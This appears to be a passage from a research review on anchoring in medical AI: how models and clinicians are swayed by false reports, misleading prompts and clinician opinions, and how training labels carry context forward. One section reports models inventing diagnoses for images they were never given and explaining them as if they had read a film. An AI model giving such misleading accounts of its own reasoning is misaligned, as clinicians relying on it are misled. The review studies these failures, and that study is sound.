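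But a good reader would also weigh how strong each piece of evidence is, because an unmistakable abnormality on the film should outweigh a vague text. Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how often that should happen. If the evidence from the text and the film is independent and normally distributed, accuracies of 83% and 67% correspond to d′ values of 1.91 and 0.88. A reader who combined the evidence perfectly would have a d′ of √(1.91² + 0.88²), or 2.10, and would get 85% of the matching cases right.

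After a text swap, the evidence would favour the text by an average of (1.91² − 0.88²)/2, or 1.43 in log odds, with a standard deviation of 2.10. The perfect reader would therefore still follow the film rather than the text in about 25% of cases. GPT-5 did so in 18%, a gap too large to be chance with 1,000 cases. By this estimate, GPT-5 gave the text slightly too much weight. Its accuracy fell by 65 points after the swap, while the perfect reader's would fall by 60. Most of GPT-5's drop is therefore what correct reasoning would produce in a reader who interprets films this badly and has no reason to suspect the text.

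Restrepo and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to prioritise the film over the text, and the scores hardly changed. This counts against the defence, because a reader who followed that instruction would have relied on the film much more often. The calculation also takes the models' poor film reading as given. For someone choosing hospital software, a film-only accuracy of 67% on a test where guessing scores 50% is a more basic problem than how the model weighs the text.

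### Old reports about other parts of the body

Restrepo and colleagues also tested "irrelevant" old reports, most of them about other parts of the body. They added these to the prompt before the current film and its own text, with dates three to 12 months earlier than the film.

With all five reports, the two largest models lost little accuracy. GPT-5 fell from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.86 to 0.85, and the negative flip rate stayed below 3% for both. Smaller models lost more, with LLaVA 1.5 falling from 0.79 to 0.66 and MedGemma 1.5 from 0.85 to 0.71, although the original MedGemma lost only four points. Neither medical training nor being a newer version reliably protected a model's accuracy.

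Restrepo and colleagues conclude that models treat all the text they receive as equally informative, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro don't fit that conclusion. In the swap experiment, a single mismatched text had overturned most of their answers. Yet when one of the five reports described an earlier chest film that contradicted the current one, both models almost ignored it, probably because the prompt still contained a correct text about the current film. These models can apparently give a current text more weight than an old one. This test doesn't show whether they can give a film more weight than an old report, because they never had to choose between the two without the correct text.

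### A false prior report against the film

Lee and colleagues set up that competition with ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A second radiologist checked 51 of the cases and agreed that every false prior report pointed to the lure. In eight of those cases, however, the radiologist doubted or disputed the finding that the film was supposed to show.

On average across the ten models, a false prior report overturned 60.9% of the answers that had been right from the film alone, and 64.7% of the resulting errors matched the wrong answer the report suggested. Genuine prior reports overturned 28.1%, so the false content added about 33 percentage points, compared with 14 for a misleading referral. A false preliminary note about the current film overturned the most correct answers, 78.1%, while an accurate note overturned 13.3%.

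This order is roughly justified, because a reading of the current film should count for more than a reading of an older one, and both should count for more than a referral written before the scan. But Lee and colleagues did not vary the source of the text separately from its wording, so the models may have responded to the more assertive language of the notes.

Old films had much less influence than old reports. When the models received another patient's film with the lure finding, presented as the earlier film, they abandoned 35.7% of their correct answers. With the patient's real earlier film, they abandoned 29.2%. Only 18% of the errors after the false film matched the lure, but the models may have failed to recognise the lure in the old film, and nobody tested whether they could. When an arrow on the current film pointed at the true abnormality, the models still abandoned 42.4% of their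 correct answers, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

The accuracy across all 240 cases gives a better idea of what prior reports do to the newest of these models.

| Model | Film alone | With genuine prior report | With false prior report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 41.2% | 15.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2% | 35.0% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 34.2% | 21.7% |

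The scores are low partly because the models had to choose one of 12 labels, some of which overlap. Pneumonia, for example, usually appears as a consolidation, which is also a lung opacity. Lee and colleagues also limited these three models to minimal reasoning and single-letter answers, so the models might do better in ordinary use.

These figures give a rough estimate of how many prior reports can be false before supplying them lowers average accuracy. For GPT-5.5, a genuine report adds 10.8 points and a false one removes 15.0, so supplying reports raises average accuracy as long as fewer than 10.8/(10.8 + 15.0), or 42%, are false in this way. The threshold is 58% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 47% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With only 240 cases these thresholds are imprecise, but real prior reports are presumably misleading much less often. Someone who cares only about average accuracy should therefore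 supply them, even to a model that usually follows a false one. However, accuracy falls for the patients whose earlier report was wrong, and they most need an independent second reading.

### Misleading statements in exam questions

Misleading text can also come from the person who asks the question. Dietrich and co-workers (2026) at the University of Toronto gave ten language models 400 questions in the style of the American radiology board examination, half of them with images. Each had one correct and three incorrect options. According to RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, the researchers compared a neutral prompt with three kinds of misleading prompt. Authority prompts contained a confident, expert-sounding statement. Complexity prompts suggested that the more sophisticated answer was preferable. Anchoring prompts introduced a prominent but misleading fact.

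| Prompt | Accuracy on text questions | Accuracy on image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Anchoring | 80.4% | 19.9% |
| Complexity | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Authority | 63.7% | 14.6% |

Confused models choosing at random among four options would score 25%. On the image questions, the models scored lower than that with every misleading prompt, so confusion alone can't explain the result. To score 19.9%, they must have moved towards particular wrong options, unless many of their replies matched none of the four.

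Estimates of how often the anchoring prompts steered the models depend on how the models answered when they weren't steered. If they kept their neutral accuracy of 59.5% on those questions, the prompts must have steered them in 67% of all questions. If they guessed on those questions, the prompts need only have steered them in 20%. The true figure is probably closer to 67%, because a single misleading fact is unlikely to have made the models guess on every other question.

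The same kind of prompt lowered accuracy by only 4.4 points on the text questions. Some of the difference may be because the models were more accurate on those questions to begin with. But in log odds, accuracy fell by about 0.3 on the text questions and 1.8 on the image questions, so the different starting points are unlikely to explain all of it. RSNA suggests that misleading language may override visual information. A model that can't read an image well would also have more trouble refuting a false statement about it.

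These results show that the prompts strongly steered the models, but not necessarily that the models anchored as defined here. Exam candidates normally have to accept the facts in a question, so a candidate could reason correctly from a false statement and still choose the wrong option. The complexity prompts are better evidence of bias, because an answer's sophistication is little indication of whether it is right. The authority prompts lowered accuracy the most on both sets of questions, and they most resemble a prior report, in which an expert also states a conclusion with confidence.

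The five reasoning models were more accurate overall than the other five, which lost disproportionately more accuracy on the image questions. Warning the models about misleading cues recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

### Diagnoses without a film

Models may also give a diagnosis when there is no image. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about medical images without attaching any, giving only a short description of the patient. The models invented diagnoses, which changed with the description. For a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole", Claude diagnosed melanoma in nearly every response. For a 32-year-old Black woman asking about her chest X-ray, it diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, "based on demographics and classic pattern".

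The description is weak evidence for sarcoidosis, because the disease is more common in Black Americans than in white Americans but rare in both groups. A model can't recognise a classic pattern on a film it hasn't received, so an explanation that mentions the image is poor evidence that the model used it. A hospital that checked for anchoring by reading a model's explanations could mistake a guess based on the history for an interpretation of the film.

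Small changes in wording also affect the results. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", the effect disappeared in Claude but persisted in GPT-5.4. Restrepo and colleagues asked their models the same question in four formats, including a formal consultation request and a checklist. In the swap experiment, agreement between the formats (kappa) was 0.753 for GPT-5, 0.420 for MedGemma 1.5 and 0.046 for Janus-Pro, a small model. An experimenter who adds a report and rewords the question at the same time can't tell which change affected the answer.

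### Drafting a new report from the old one

Software that drafts reports needs information about earlier examinations because radiologists refer to them often. According to Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation*, more than 67% of the patients in MIMIC-CXR had more than one examination. Some systems receive only the old film, some only the old report, and many both. Most use only the most recent previous examination, partly because older ones can mislead the model.

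Leaving out the old material causes errors too. Radiologists' reports often contain phrases such as "unchanged" and "new from prior exam". *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) explains that models trained on these reports without the earlier examinations still learn to write such phrases, and so invent comparisons with scans that don't exist.

Supplying the old report creates a different temptation, which follows from how these models work. A typical drafting model writes one word at a time. If X stands for everything in the prompt, including the film, the history and the prior report, the probability that the model assigns to a whole report is:

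p(report) = p(word 1 | X) × p(word 2 | X, word 1) × p(word 3 | X, words 1 and 2) × …

Developers train the model to maximize this probability for the reports that radiologists wrote. If those reports mostly repeat earlier findings, the model can do well by copying from the old report in X, even if it hasn't compared the films.

Follow-up reports mostly describe no change. In *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation*, Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the descriptions of change in MIMIC-CXR's follow-up reports. Of these descriptions, 59% were of no change, 10% of improvement and 11% of worsening, while 18% concerned tubes and other devices.

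Wang and colleagues then compared seven drafting models on 1,755 follow-up cases. They scored each kind of change with F1, which combines the share of a model's statements that are correct with the share of true changes it reports. A perfect score is 100%. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Earlier material supplied | No change | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
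| R2Gen | None | 54.5% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| MedVersa | None | 52.2% | 12.0% | 17.3% |
| L_R2Gen | Film and report | 59.3% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Libra | Film | 66.5% | 22.4% | 24.3% |
| MAIRA-2 | Film and report | 67.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |

R2Gen scored 54.5% on "no change" without any information about the past, so it must have benefited from how common the phrase is. MAIRA-2's 67.3% is only about 13 points higher, so it is much less impressive than it first appears. The scores for improvement and worsening are better evidence of whether a model can compare two examinations, and no model reached 25% on either.

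L_R2Gen is a version of R2Gen that also receives earlier films and reports, so comparing the two gives some idea of what the extra material adds. With it, the F1 score for naming the right diseases rose from 33.2% to 42.4%. The score for recognising "no change" rose by about five points, but the score for recognising that a patient had worsened fell slightly.

A model that has the old film may gain little from the old report. Libra received the old film without the report and did about as well as MAIRA-2, which received both. This is weak evidence because the models differ in other ways, but it is similar to Aideyan, Berbaum and Smith's experimental finding that old reports prompted few new observations once radiologists had seen the old films.

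Low scores for worsening don't prove that the models copied "unchanged" from old reports. Wang and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if the model left out the disease, and the scores don't separate these omissions from false claims of stability. Their labelling model made mistakes too, with an F1 score of only 72.2% for recognising "worsened" in real reports.

More seriously, this kind of scoring can reward copied errors. Wang and colleagues treat the radiologist's report as the correct answer. If the radiologist repeated a mistake from the old report, a model gains credit for repeating it and loses credit for correcting it. A developer who selected models by these scores could favour the ones most prone to alliterative error.

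*AnchorDiff* (2026) offers some indirect evidence of copying. It describes a drafting model that fills in missing words throughout the report instead of writing from left to right. (The "anchors" in its name are clinical terms that organise the text, not the bias.) The paper argues that word-by-word models can find more abnormalities by copying or paraphrasing the prior report, but that doing so also reinforces shortcuts. AnchorDiff's drafts were more cautious, and its advantage was larger when no model received a prior report. This is compatible with copying, but the comparison uses overall scores, and a model that used the old report to decide where to look on the new film could also find more abnormalities.

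Repeated omissions are especially hard to interpret because models that draft reports leave out abnormalities even without an old report to copy. *ReportQA* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and found a strong bias towards negative findings in the reports the models wrote. Asking the models about findings one at a time worked better.

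Suppose a model received last year's report of clear upper lungs for the man with the hidden nodule, and its draft also described them as clear. It might have copied the sentence, followed a general tendency to write normal findings, or failed to detect the nodule. Lee and colleagues' false reports come closest to separating these explanations, but their models chose labels from a list instead of writing reports. A direct test would use the same films to produce one draft with the old report as written, one with a corrected version that mentions the nodule, and one with no old report. If, over many cases, the model consistently mentioned nodules without the old report but omitted them when given the uncorrected one, the old report would be the cause.

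## Putting clinicians and models on the same cases

False information can mislead both radiologists and models, but most experiments tested them separately, with different images, false information and scoring, so the results can't show which anchors more. No published experiment appears to have given radiologists and models the same medical images with the same misleading context. The closest experiment used short written cases, and the models followed the misleading detail about three times as often as the clinicians.

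### One added detail

*Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, by Nadkarni, Omar and their team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, tested clinicians and models on cases like those seen in family medicine and urgent care. The team wrote 100 cases, each with four possible diagnoses, one of which they considered the most probable. A second version of each case added one detail, such as a trip, a job or a relative's illness, that brings to mind a less likely diagnosis, called the lure. The lure was among the four options in both versions, so only the added detail differed.

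Forty-seven clinicians each answered 24 questions based on 21 of the cases, and half of the questions included the added detail. Twenty-two models answered all 100 cases in both versions, with the options in four different orders. Clinicians and models had to choose the single most probable diagnosis. The table gives the results for the 21 shared cases, without and with the detail. The three strongest models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

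| Group | Chose the lure | Chose the intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.0% to 27.8% | 86.3% to 54.6% |
| All models | 1.4% to 84.9% | 90.9% to 12.4% |
| Three strongest models | 0.1% to 59.4% | 99.1% to 39.0% |

The added detail increased lure selection by 57.6 percentage points more in the models than in the clinicians (95% CI 50.2 to 65.2). Out of 12 cases with the detail, the average clinician chose the lure in about three and the average model in about ten. Every model chose the lure more often than the clinicians did, with rates from 54% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Google's small Gemma 4 26B. For the three strongest models, the increase was about 34 points larger than for the clinicians.

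The clinicians' mistakes were also less uniform. Their accuracy fell by 32 points, as choices of the lure rose by 26 points and choices of the other wrong answers rose by six, so the detail seems to have confused them a little as well as drawing them to the lure. In the models, the other wrong answers fell from about 8% to 3%. On these cases, the models' answers shifted toward the lure much more than the clinicians' did.

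### When the lure may be right

One of the cases is a 22-year-old man who has had a fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days. The intended answer is an upper respiratory tract infection. In the second version, he returned from Nigeria about a week ago. The lure is malaria, which Nadkarni and Omar consider far less likely than a common viral illness.

They may be right, but the correct choice depends on how common malaria is among feverish young men who have just been in Nigeria, not among feverish young men in general. The trip is strong evidence, as some invented figures show. Suppose the odds of malaria are 1 to 20,000 before anyone mentions travel, and that a quarter of malaria patients, but only one in 10,000 other patients with a fever, have just come back from Nigeria. The likelihood ratio is 0.25/0.0001, or 2,500, which raises the odds to 0.125, a probability of 11%, so a respiratory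 infection is still the best answer. If the odds had started at 1 to 2,000, the probability of malaria would be 56%, and malaria, the lure, would be the best answer.

Physicians on the study team reviewed the cases and revised or removed any in which the detail seemed to make the lure the most probable diagnosis. The independent support for the answer key is weaker, because the 47 clinicians chose the intended diagnosis 86% of the time without the detail, which can't confirm that it is still the best answer when the detail is added. Nadkarni and Omar argue that disease prevalence doesn't affect their comparison, because only the detail changes between the two versions. That is true for testing whether the detail changed the answers, but prevalence does matter for judging whether it changed them too much.

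Still, much of the models' shift toward the lures was probably excessive. The strongest models chose the lures in 59% of cases, compared with 89% in the main panel of 20 models. If the lures had usually been the best answers, the strongest models should have chosen them at least as often as the others did.

The most probable diagnosis is also not always the most useful one. If missing malaria is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary blood test, a doctor should order the test whenever the probability of malaria exceeds about 1%. A model that answers "malaria" when the probability is 11% gets the exam question wrong, but it may give the doctor a more useful reminder than one that answers "respiratory infection". A radiologist's report can avoid this conflict by naming both the most likely diagnosis and the dangerous one that someone needs to rule out.

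The clinicians seem to have taken the question literally. They chose the lure 157 times when the detail was present. They gave "ruling out a serious diagnosis" as the reason only twice, and "anchored on a case detail" in 96 cases. The models answered the same question, but their developers may have trained them to be wary of dangerous diseases.

A forced choice also doesn't show how far each judgement moved. The researchers used settings that make a model give its most probable answer nearly every time, so a model that puts malaria at 51% gives the same answer as one that puts it at 99%. Among clinicians whose estimates were scattered around 50%, only about half would choose malaria. The large gap in lure selection could therefore come from a smaller gap in the underlying estimates. Asking both groups for probabilities would show whether it does.

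### The other 79 cases

The added detail had a far smaller effect on the models in the 79 cases that the clinicians did not see. The results for those cases come from subtracting the results for the 21 shared cases from those for the full set of 100.

| Models | 21 shared cases | All 100 cases | Other 79 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main panel of 20 | 1.6% to 88.7% | 23.1% to 57.9% | 28.8% to 49.7% |
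| Three strongest | 0.1% to 59.4% | 22.6% to 50.7% | 28.6% to 48.4% |

In the main panel, lure selection rose by 87 points in the shared cases and by 21 points in the others. The other cases' higher starting point can't explain the difference, because the odds of choosing the lure rose about 480-fold in the shared cases and only 2.4-fold in the others. The 21-point increase is slightly smaller than the clinicians' 26-point increase on the shared cases. Clinicians' lure selection might also have risen less on the other cases, so this doesn't show that models and people are equally susceptible there. But it makes 57.6 points a poor estimate of the general gap between models and clinicians. The confidence interval around that figure accounts for variation in the clinicians and models sampled, but not in the cases.

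The other cases may also have less reliable answers. Even without the added detail, the three strongest models chose the intended diagnosis in only about 56% of them, compared with 99% of the shared cases. No outside clinicians answered these other cases, so it is unclear whether the models were wrong or the intended diagnoses were debatable.

### Which clinicians, and which models

The result depends heavily on which clinicians took part, especially their specialty. The group included 37 senior doctors and residents, eight medical students and two people in other clinical roles. Leaving out the students lowers the clinicians' lure selection only from 27.8% to 25.0%, but specialties differed much more. Twelve family doctors, who see such cases all the time, chose the lure in 4.9% of the cases with the detail. Eleven participants from specialties outside primary care, internal medicine and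 paediatrics did so in 49.2%, close to GPT-5.5's 53.6%. These groups are small and the data come from an interim analysis, so the exact figures could change. Radiologists did not form a separate group, and no case included an image.

The researchers switched off the models' reasoning so that all 22 worked under the same conditions. Hospitals could leave it on, which might reduce the effect. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a clinician's misleading list of diagnoses. Without reasoning, GPT-5 became 10.4 points less likely to include the correct diagnosis in its own list. With higher reasoning settings, the loss was between 1.7 and 4.4 points. Reasoning also reduced Qwen3's loss from 11.7 points to 3.9, but longer reasoning had no consistent effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

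Reasoning does not fully remove anchoring either. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), reviewers looked for errors in the written reasoning of 17 models. They found errors in 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations, and anchoring was the most common cognitive bias among them. The error rate ranged from 1.7% for the best models to 26.7% for the worst.

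The comparison with unhurried clinicians may be fairer than it seems, because they answered quickly. With the detail present, they took a median of 9 seconds to choose the correct answer and 12 seconds to choose the lure. If they had chosen the lure to save effort, those answers should have been faster, although the cases in which they chose it may have been harder.

### Earlier comparisons with clinicians

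Before the Mount Sinai experiment, researchers mostly compared new results from models with old results from people. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, wrote two versions of a case for each of ten biases. They told GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro to answer as 500 clinicians who varied in specialty, experience and location.

In *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, Petrova (2025) reports that GPT-4 showed nine of the ten biases. GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of answers when the case gave survival rates and in 12% when it gave the equivalent death rates. This 63-point gap was larger than the 34-point gap in earlier studies of physicians. GPT-4 always listed a clot in the lungs as a possible diagnosis when a case began with the patient coughing up blood, but did so in only 26% of answers when the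 same case began with the patient's chronic lung disease. This effect of order resembles the one in Tversky and Kahneman's multiplication experiment, though a doctor may mention a symptom first to signal that it matters most.

These comparisons are weaker than the Mount Sinai one because the physicians answered different versions of the cases, years earlier. The 500 simulated clinicians were one model given 500 descriptions, and the descriptions did not significantly change its susceptibility, so they add little to the sample. Gemini did not show the surgery effect, and some of its other biases ran in the opposite direction from people's, while the other model shared the human biases.

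GPT-4 did better than people at a task relevant to the malaria case. When Wang and Redelmeier stated how common a disease was, it calculated almost perfectly how likely a patient with a positive test was to have the disease. The Mount Sinai cases gave no such figures, so a model had to supply the base rate itself, and being able to apply a base rate was little help if it didn't recall the right one.

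Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, tested more cases but no clinicians. They added one sentence in favour of a wrong answer to each of 1,273 questions from the American medical licensing exam. They wrote seven versions of the sentence, each representing a different bias. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 62.7% when the sentence presented the wrong answer as doctors' most common diagnosis in such cases. GPT-3.5's fell from 49.7% to 23.9% when the sentence presented the wrong answer as the view of most colleagues.

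The sentences differ greatly as evidence. The agreement of most colleagues would be a good reason to reconsider, but the use of herbal remedies in the patient's culture is almost irrelevant to the diagnosis. The sentence about colleagues hurt performance the most across the six models, though some of that effect may reflect reasonable deference.

Newer models vary just as much. When *HALF* (2025) repeated the test, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 92.5% without the added sentences and lost an average of 1.9 points with them. DeepSeek V3 lost 25 points when the added sentence described the wrong answer as the most frequent diagnosis.

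The script concordance test, which medical schools use to train and assess students, measures how much a new fact changes a reader's judgement. The reader sees a case, receives one more piece of information, and judges how much it raises or lowers the likelihood of a diagnosis. McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 such questions, described in PCMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* Ten models did about as well as junior medical students but worse than senior residents and attending physicians, according to ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*. The models struggled most with irrelevant facts, which they tried to explain instead of ignoring. This fits the Mount Sinai result. But script concordance tests are scored by agreement with a panel of experts, so a reader can score well by changing their judgement as much as the experts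 do, even if the experts change theirs too much.

The preprint of that study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, also reports that OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length. Longer reasoning can evidently give a model more chances to read meaning into an irrelevant fact.

### A clinician's opinion as context

Lopez and colleagues tested how models respond to another reader's conclusions, such as those in a prior report. They used 61 difficult published cases and 21 versions of eight models. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps on its own. It then received the case again with a clinician's list and an instruction to do its own analysis. The list had an expert version, which included the correct diagnosis, and a misleading version, which left it out.

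On average, the expert list made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the correct diagnosis, and the misleading list made them 5.4 points less likely. By this measure, clinicians' opinions would improve the average result unless more than 20.4/(20.4 + 5.4), or 79%, of them were misleading. But this calculation overstates the benefit of the opinions. A model could gain from the expert list just by copying it. The misleading list only had to omit the correct diagnosis, so a model could copy every wrong item without lowering its score if it also added the right one.

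Losses also varied widely between models, which the averages don't reflect. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points with the misleading list, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost none. Reasoning versions of several models showed no statistically significant loss.

Repeating a bad recommendation may matter more than omitting a diagnosis. The misleading clinicians also proposed next steps that an inexperienced doctor might order, and medical experts graded the harm each could cause. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least some of the time, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, both at their highest reasoning settings. The average across all the models was 32%, but they repeated only 5% of these steps in more than half of their attempts.

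If a model has already seen a clinician's opinion, its agreement is weak evidence that the clinician is right. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a trial in which a model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, and in 3% when it answered first.

Models also respond to who holds the opinion. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models diagnose 1,035 written cases, then told them that either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. All seven were less accurate after the clinicians' opinion than after the neighbours', by 4.6 to 38.2 points. To check that the source itself mattered, the researchers repeated the test on GPT-5-mini, changing only the description of the source. Its accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians and 71.8%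 with neighbours. This 7-point gap is about half of GPT-5-mini's gap in the main experiment, so differences in wording may explain the rest.

Experienced clinicians deserve more trust than neighbours, and a weak model has good reason to defer to them. The small medical model Med42-8B diagnosed 49% of the licensing exam cases correctly on its own, but only 8% after seeing the clinicians' wrong opinion. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 75% to 56%. The stronger model was right to defer less, but we can't tell whether either model deferred too much without knowing how often such clinicians are correct. When Fang and colleagues described a panel of five clinicians, accuracy rose with the number who supported the correct diagnosis, even when the majority opinion stayed the same. So the models were at least responding to the amount of support, not just repeating a diagnosis that someone had mentioned.

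### The same facts in different words

Rewording a case should have no effect if it adds no evidence. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, used a language model to retell 1,000 exam cases in three ways, one in a clinician's style and two in the patient's own voice, emphasizing either money and work or family and tradition. A check by a language model confirmed that each retelling kept the original facts.

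All 12 open models tested were less accurate with the patients' stories than with the clinical wording. Average accuracy was 63.5% with the clinical wording, 54.6% with the stories about money and work, and 53.1% with those about family and tradition. In one story, a patient with Pick's disease, a form of dementia, said he did not see "phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of 11 models diagnosed him correctly from the clinical version, which stated that he had no hallucinations. When given the story instead, eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes hallucinations.

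Singh and colleagues call this "narrative anchoring", but most of their evidence doesn't show anchoring as defined here. They measured a loss of accuracy, not movement towards a particular lure, and a model may lose accuracy because a long, indirect story is harder to understand. The stories were more than twice as long as the clinical versions, and most added medically relevant details. The model that wrote them was also set to produce more varied text.

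Some checks make these differences less likely to explain the whole effect. Accuracy fell by about the same amount for shorter and longer stories, and for stories with few added details. In 84 stories, the generating model had also copied out the entire original case, and accuracy on those stories was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical retelling. The first version of the work, *Same Facts, Different Diagnosis*, described the style of speech as the only thing that varied. Singh and colleagues have since withdrawn that claim and now say they cannot separate style from how they generated the stories.

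*Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) later found almost no effect. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gave an identical main diagnosis for two styles of speech in 378 of 400 cases, and its answers in the other 22 differed only in detail. Singh and colleagues tested older and smaller models and used different retellings, either of which may explain the disagreement. Three physicians checked a sample of Singh and colleagues' stories for missing facts, but no clinicians tried to make diagnoses from the stories. People might also do worse with a rambling story than with a tidy summary.

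### Radiologists, models and the same images

Several experiments come close to the missing comparison in radiology. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) gave models and three medical students the same images of typical and unusual anatomy, but the misleading expectation came from knowledge of normal anatomy rather than from anything the readers were told. In *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models*, more clinical information did not significantly improve the models' accuracy, which remained below the radiologists' overall. But the models worked from written descriptions of the images, and all the clinical information was genuine.

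*Does AI Crowd Out Context?* had radiologists interpret chest X-rays with and without the clinical history and an AI prediction. Without the prediction, they benefited most from the history in the cases where it was most valuable. When they also saw the prediction, this pattern reversed. The experiment shows that one kind of context can interfere with another, but not whether the AI would have followed a misleading history, because the AI was not given the history.

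Much of the material for a direct comparison already exists. Radiologists could read Lee and colleagues' 240 chest films with the same true and misleading texts and the same 12 answer options that the models were given. The eight films on which the checking radiologist doubted the intended finding would need replacing.

Such an experiment should also record whether the same cases mislead both groups, because two groups can anchor equally often but on different cases. Suppose a false report misleads radiologists in 30% of cases and a model in 60%. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in 18% of cases, but the overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. The model would be right in every case that misled the radiologists if there were no overlap, and in none of them if the overlap were 30%.

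Existing evidence is mixed on whether clinicians and models make the same errors. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed from models' errors more than the models' errors differed from each other. They also cite a mammography study in which the cancers that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI.

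## Where the models' anchoring comes from

A model and a radiologist could make the same mistakes on the same films for different reasons. At least five explanations could account for anchoring in models, and no published experiment appears to have distinguished between them for clinical text. The evidence suggests that models anchor before anyone trains them to please users, that post-training then changes the effect, and that models learn some of radiologists' habits from their reports. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether models anchor because people do.

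| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Models imitate anchored human writing | Models anchor less if their training text contains fewer anchored judgements |
| Radiologists' reports carry the influence of the history and earlier reports into the training data | Training on such reports increases anchoring, while training on readings of the film alone reduces it |
| Post-training rewards deference to the user | Base models anchor little, and a statement has more effect when it comes from the user |
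| Models extract too little from images | Models anchor less when the abnormality is obvious, or when they also receive an accurate written description of the film |
| Uncertain answers are easier to move | Anchoring depends on how sure the model was beforehand, whatever the context |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and their predictions partly overlap. A model that reads a film badly will also be unsure of its answer, so poor use of images and uncertainty both predict more anchoring on faint abnormalities. Questions without images help separate the two, because poor use of images can't explain anchoring on them. Imitation is the hardest explanation to isolate, because a model could also learn to follow earlier text from documents that are consistent but contain no anchoring.

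### What radiology reports teach a model

Radiology models learn largely from reports written by radiologists who had usually seen the patient's history and any earlier reports. Suppose oedema (fluid in the lungs) persists in half of the patients whose last report mentioned it, but radiologists, swayed by that report, describe it again in 70% of them. A model that has learned to predict the new reports perfectly will give these patients, on average, a 70% chance of oedema, which is 20 percentage points too high. It would anchor on prior reports even if it had no general tendency to rely on earlier text.

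The best evidence that context gets into the training data comes from comparing labels based on films with labels based on reports. Developers often train and test models on labels extracted from reports, such as "oedema: yes". *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of labels for 500 chest X-ray studies from CheXpert, a public collection. For the first set, five radiologists read the films without the report or the patient's records, and their majority vote set each label. For the second, another radiologist read the summary section of the original report without seeing the films.

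The two sets often disagreed. In 49 studies the report was positive for oedema but the image readers saw none, and in 65 the report was positive for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) but the readers saw none. The published agreement scores imply that these were 49 of 101 positive reports for oedema and 65 of 158 for effusion, even when uncertain wording counts as agreement.

A radiologist who reviewed the disagreements attributed some of them to diagnoses carried forward from earlier studies. The reports used phrases such as "nearly resolved", which make sense only to someone who knows the earlier films. One report mentioned "decreased pulmonary edema" in a patient whose current film showed no oedema, according to the image readers.

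This shows that context influences the labels, but not that it influences them too much. A radiologist who saw obvious fluid last week has good reason to read a faint haze today as what is left of it. The image readers may have missed real fluid because they lacked that information, and they may also have used a stricter threshold. Only an independent test, such as a same-day CT scan, could show how many of the carried-forward diagnoses were mistakes.

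Reports also leave out findings that the radiologist considers already known. In 101 studies, the image readers saw an enlarged heart but the report label was negative. Jain and colleagues explain that patients in intensive care have many films in a row, and radiologists don't consistently mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed significantly. A model trained on such reports could learn to omit known abnormalities, which would be hard to distinguish from repeating an earlier radiologist's oversight.

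Some disagreements have nothing to do with context. The radiologist who labelled the reports left a general category blank when a more specific one applied, which probably explains most of the disagreements about lung opacity. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) also found a "surprisingly large discrepancy" between what radiologists saw and what they reported in 1,000 other chest X-ray studies. So the overall disagreement is a poor measure of anchoring in the labels. This disagreement can also go unnoticed, because a model trained on faulty labels can appear to do well when its developers test it against equally faulty ones, as *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out.

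### Comparisons with scans that don't exist

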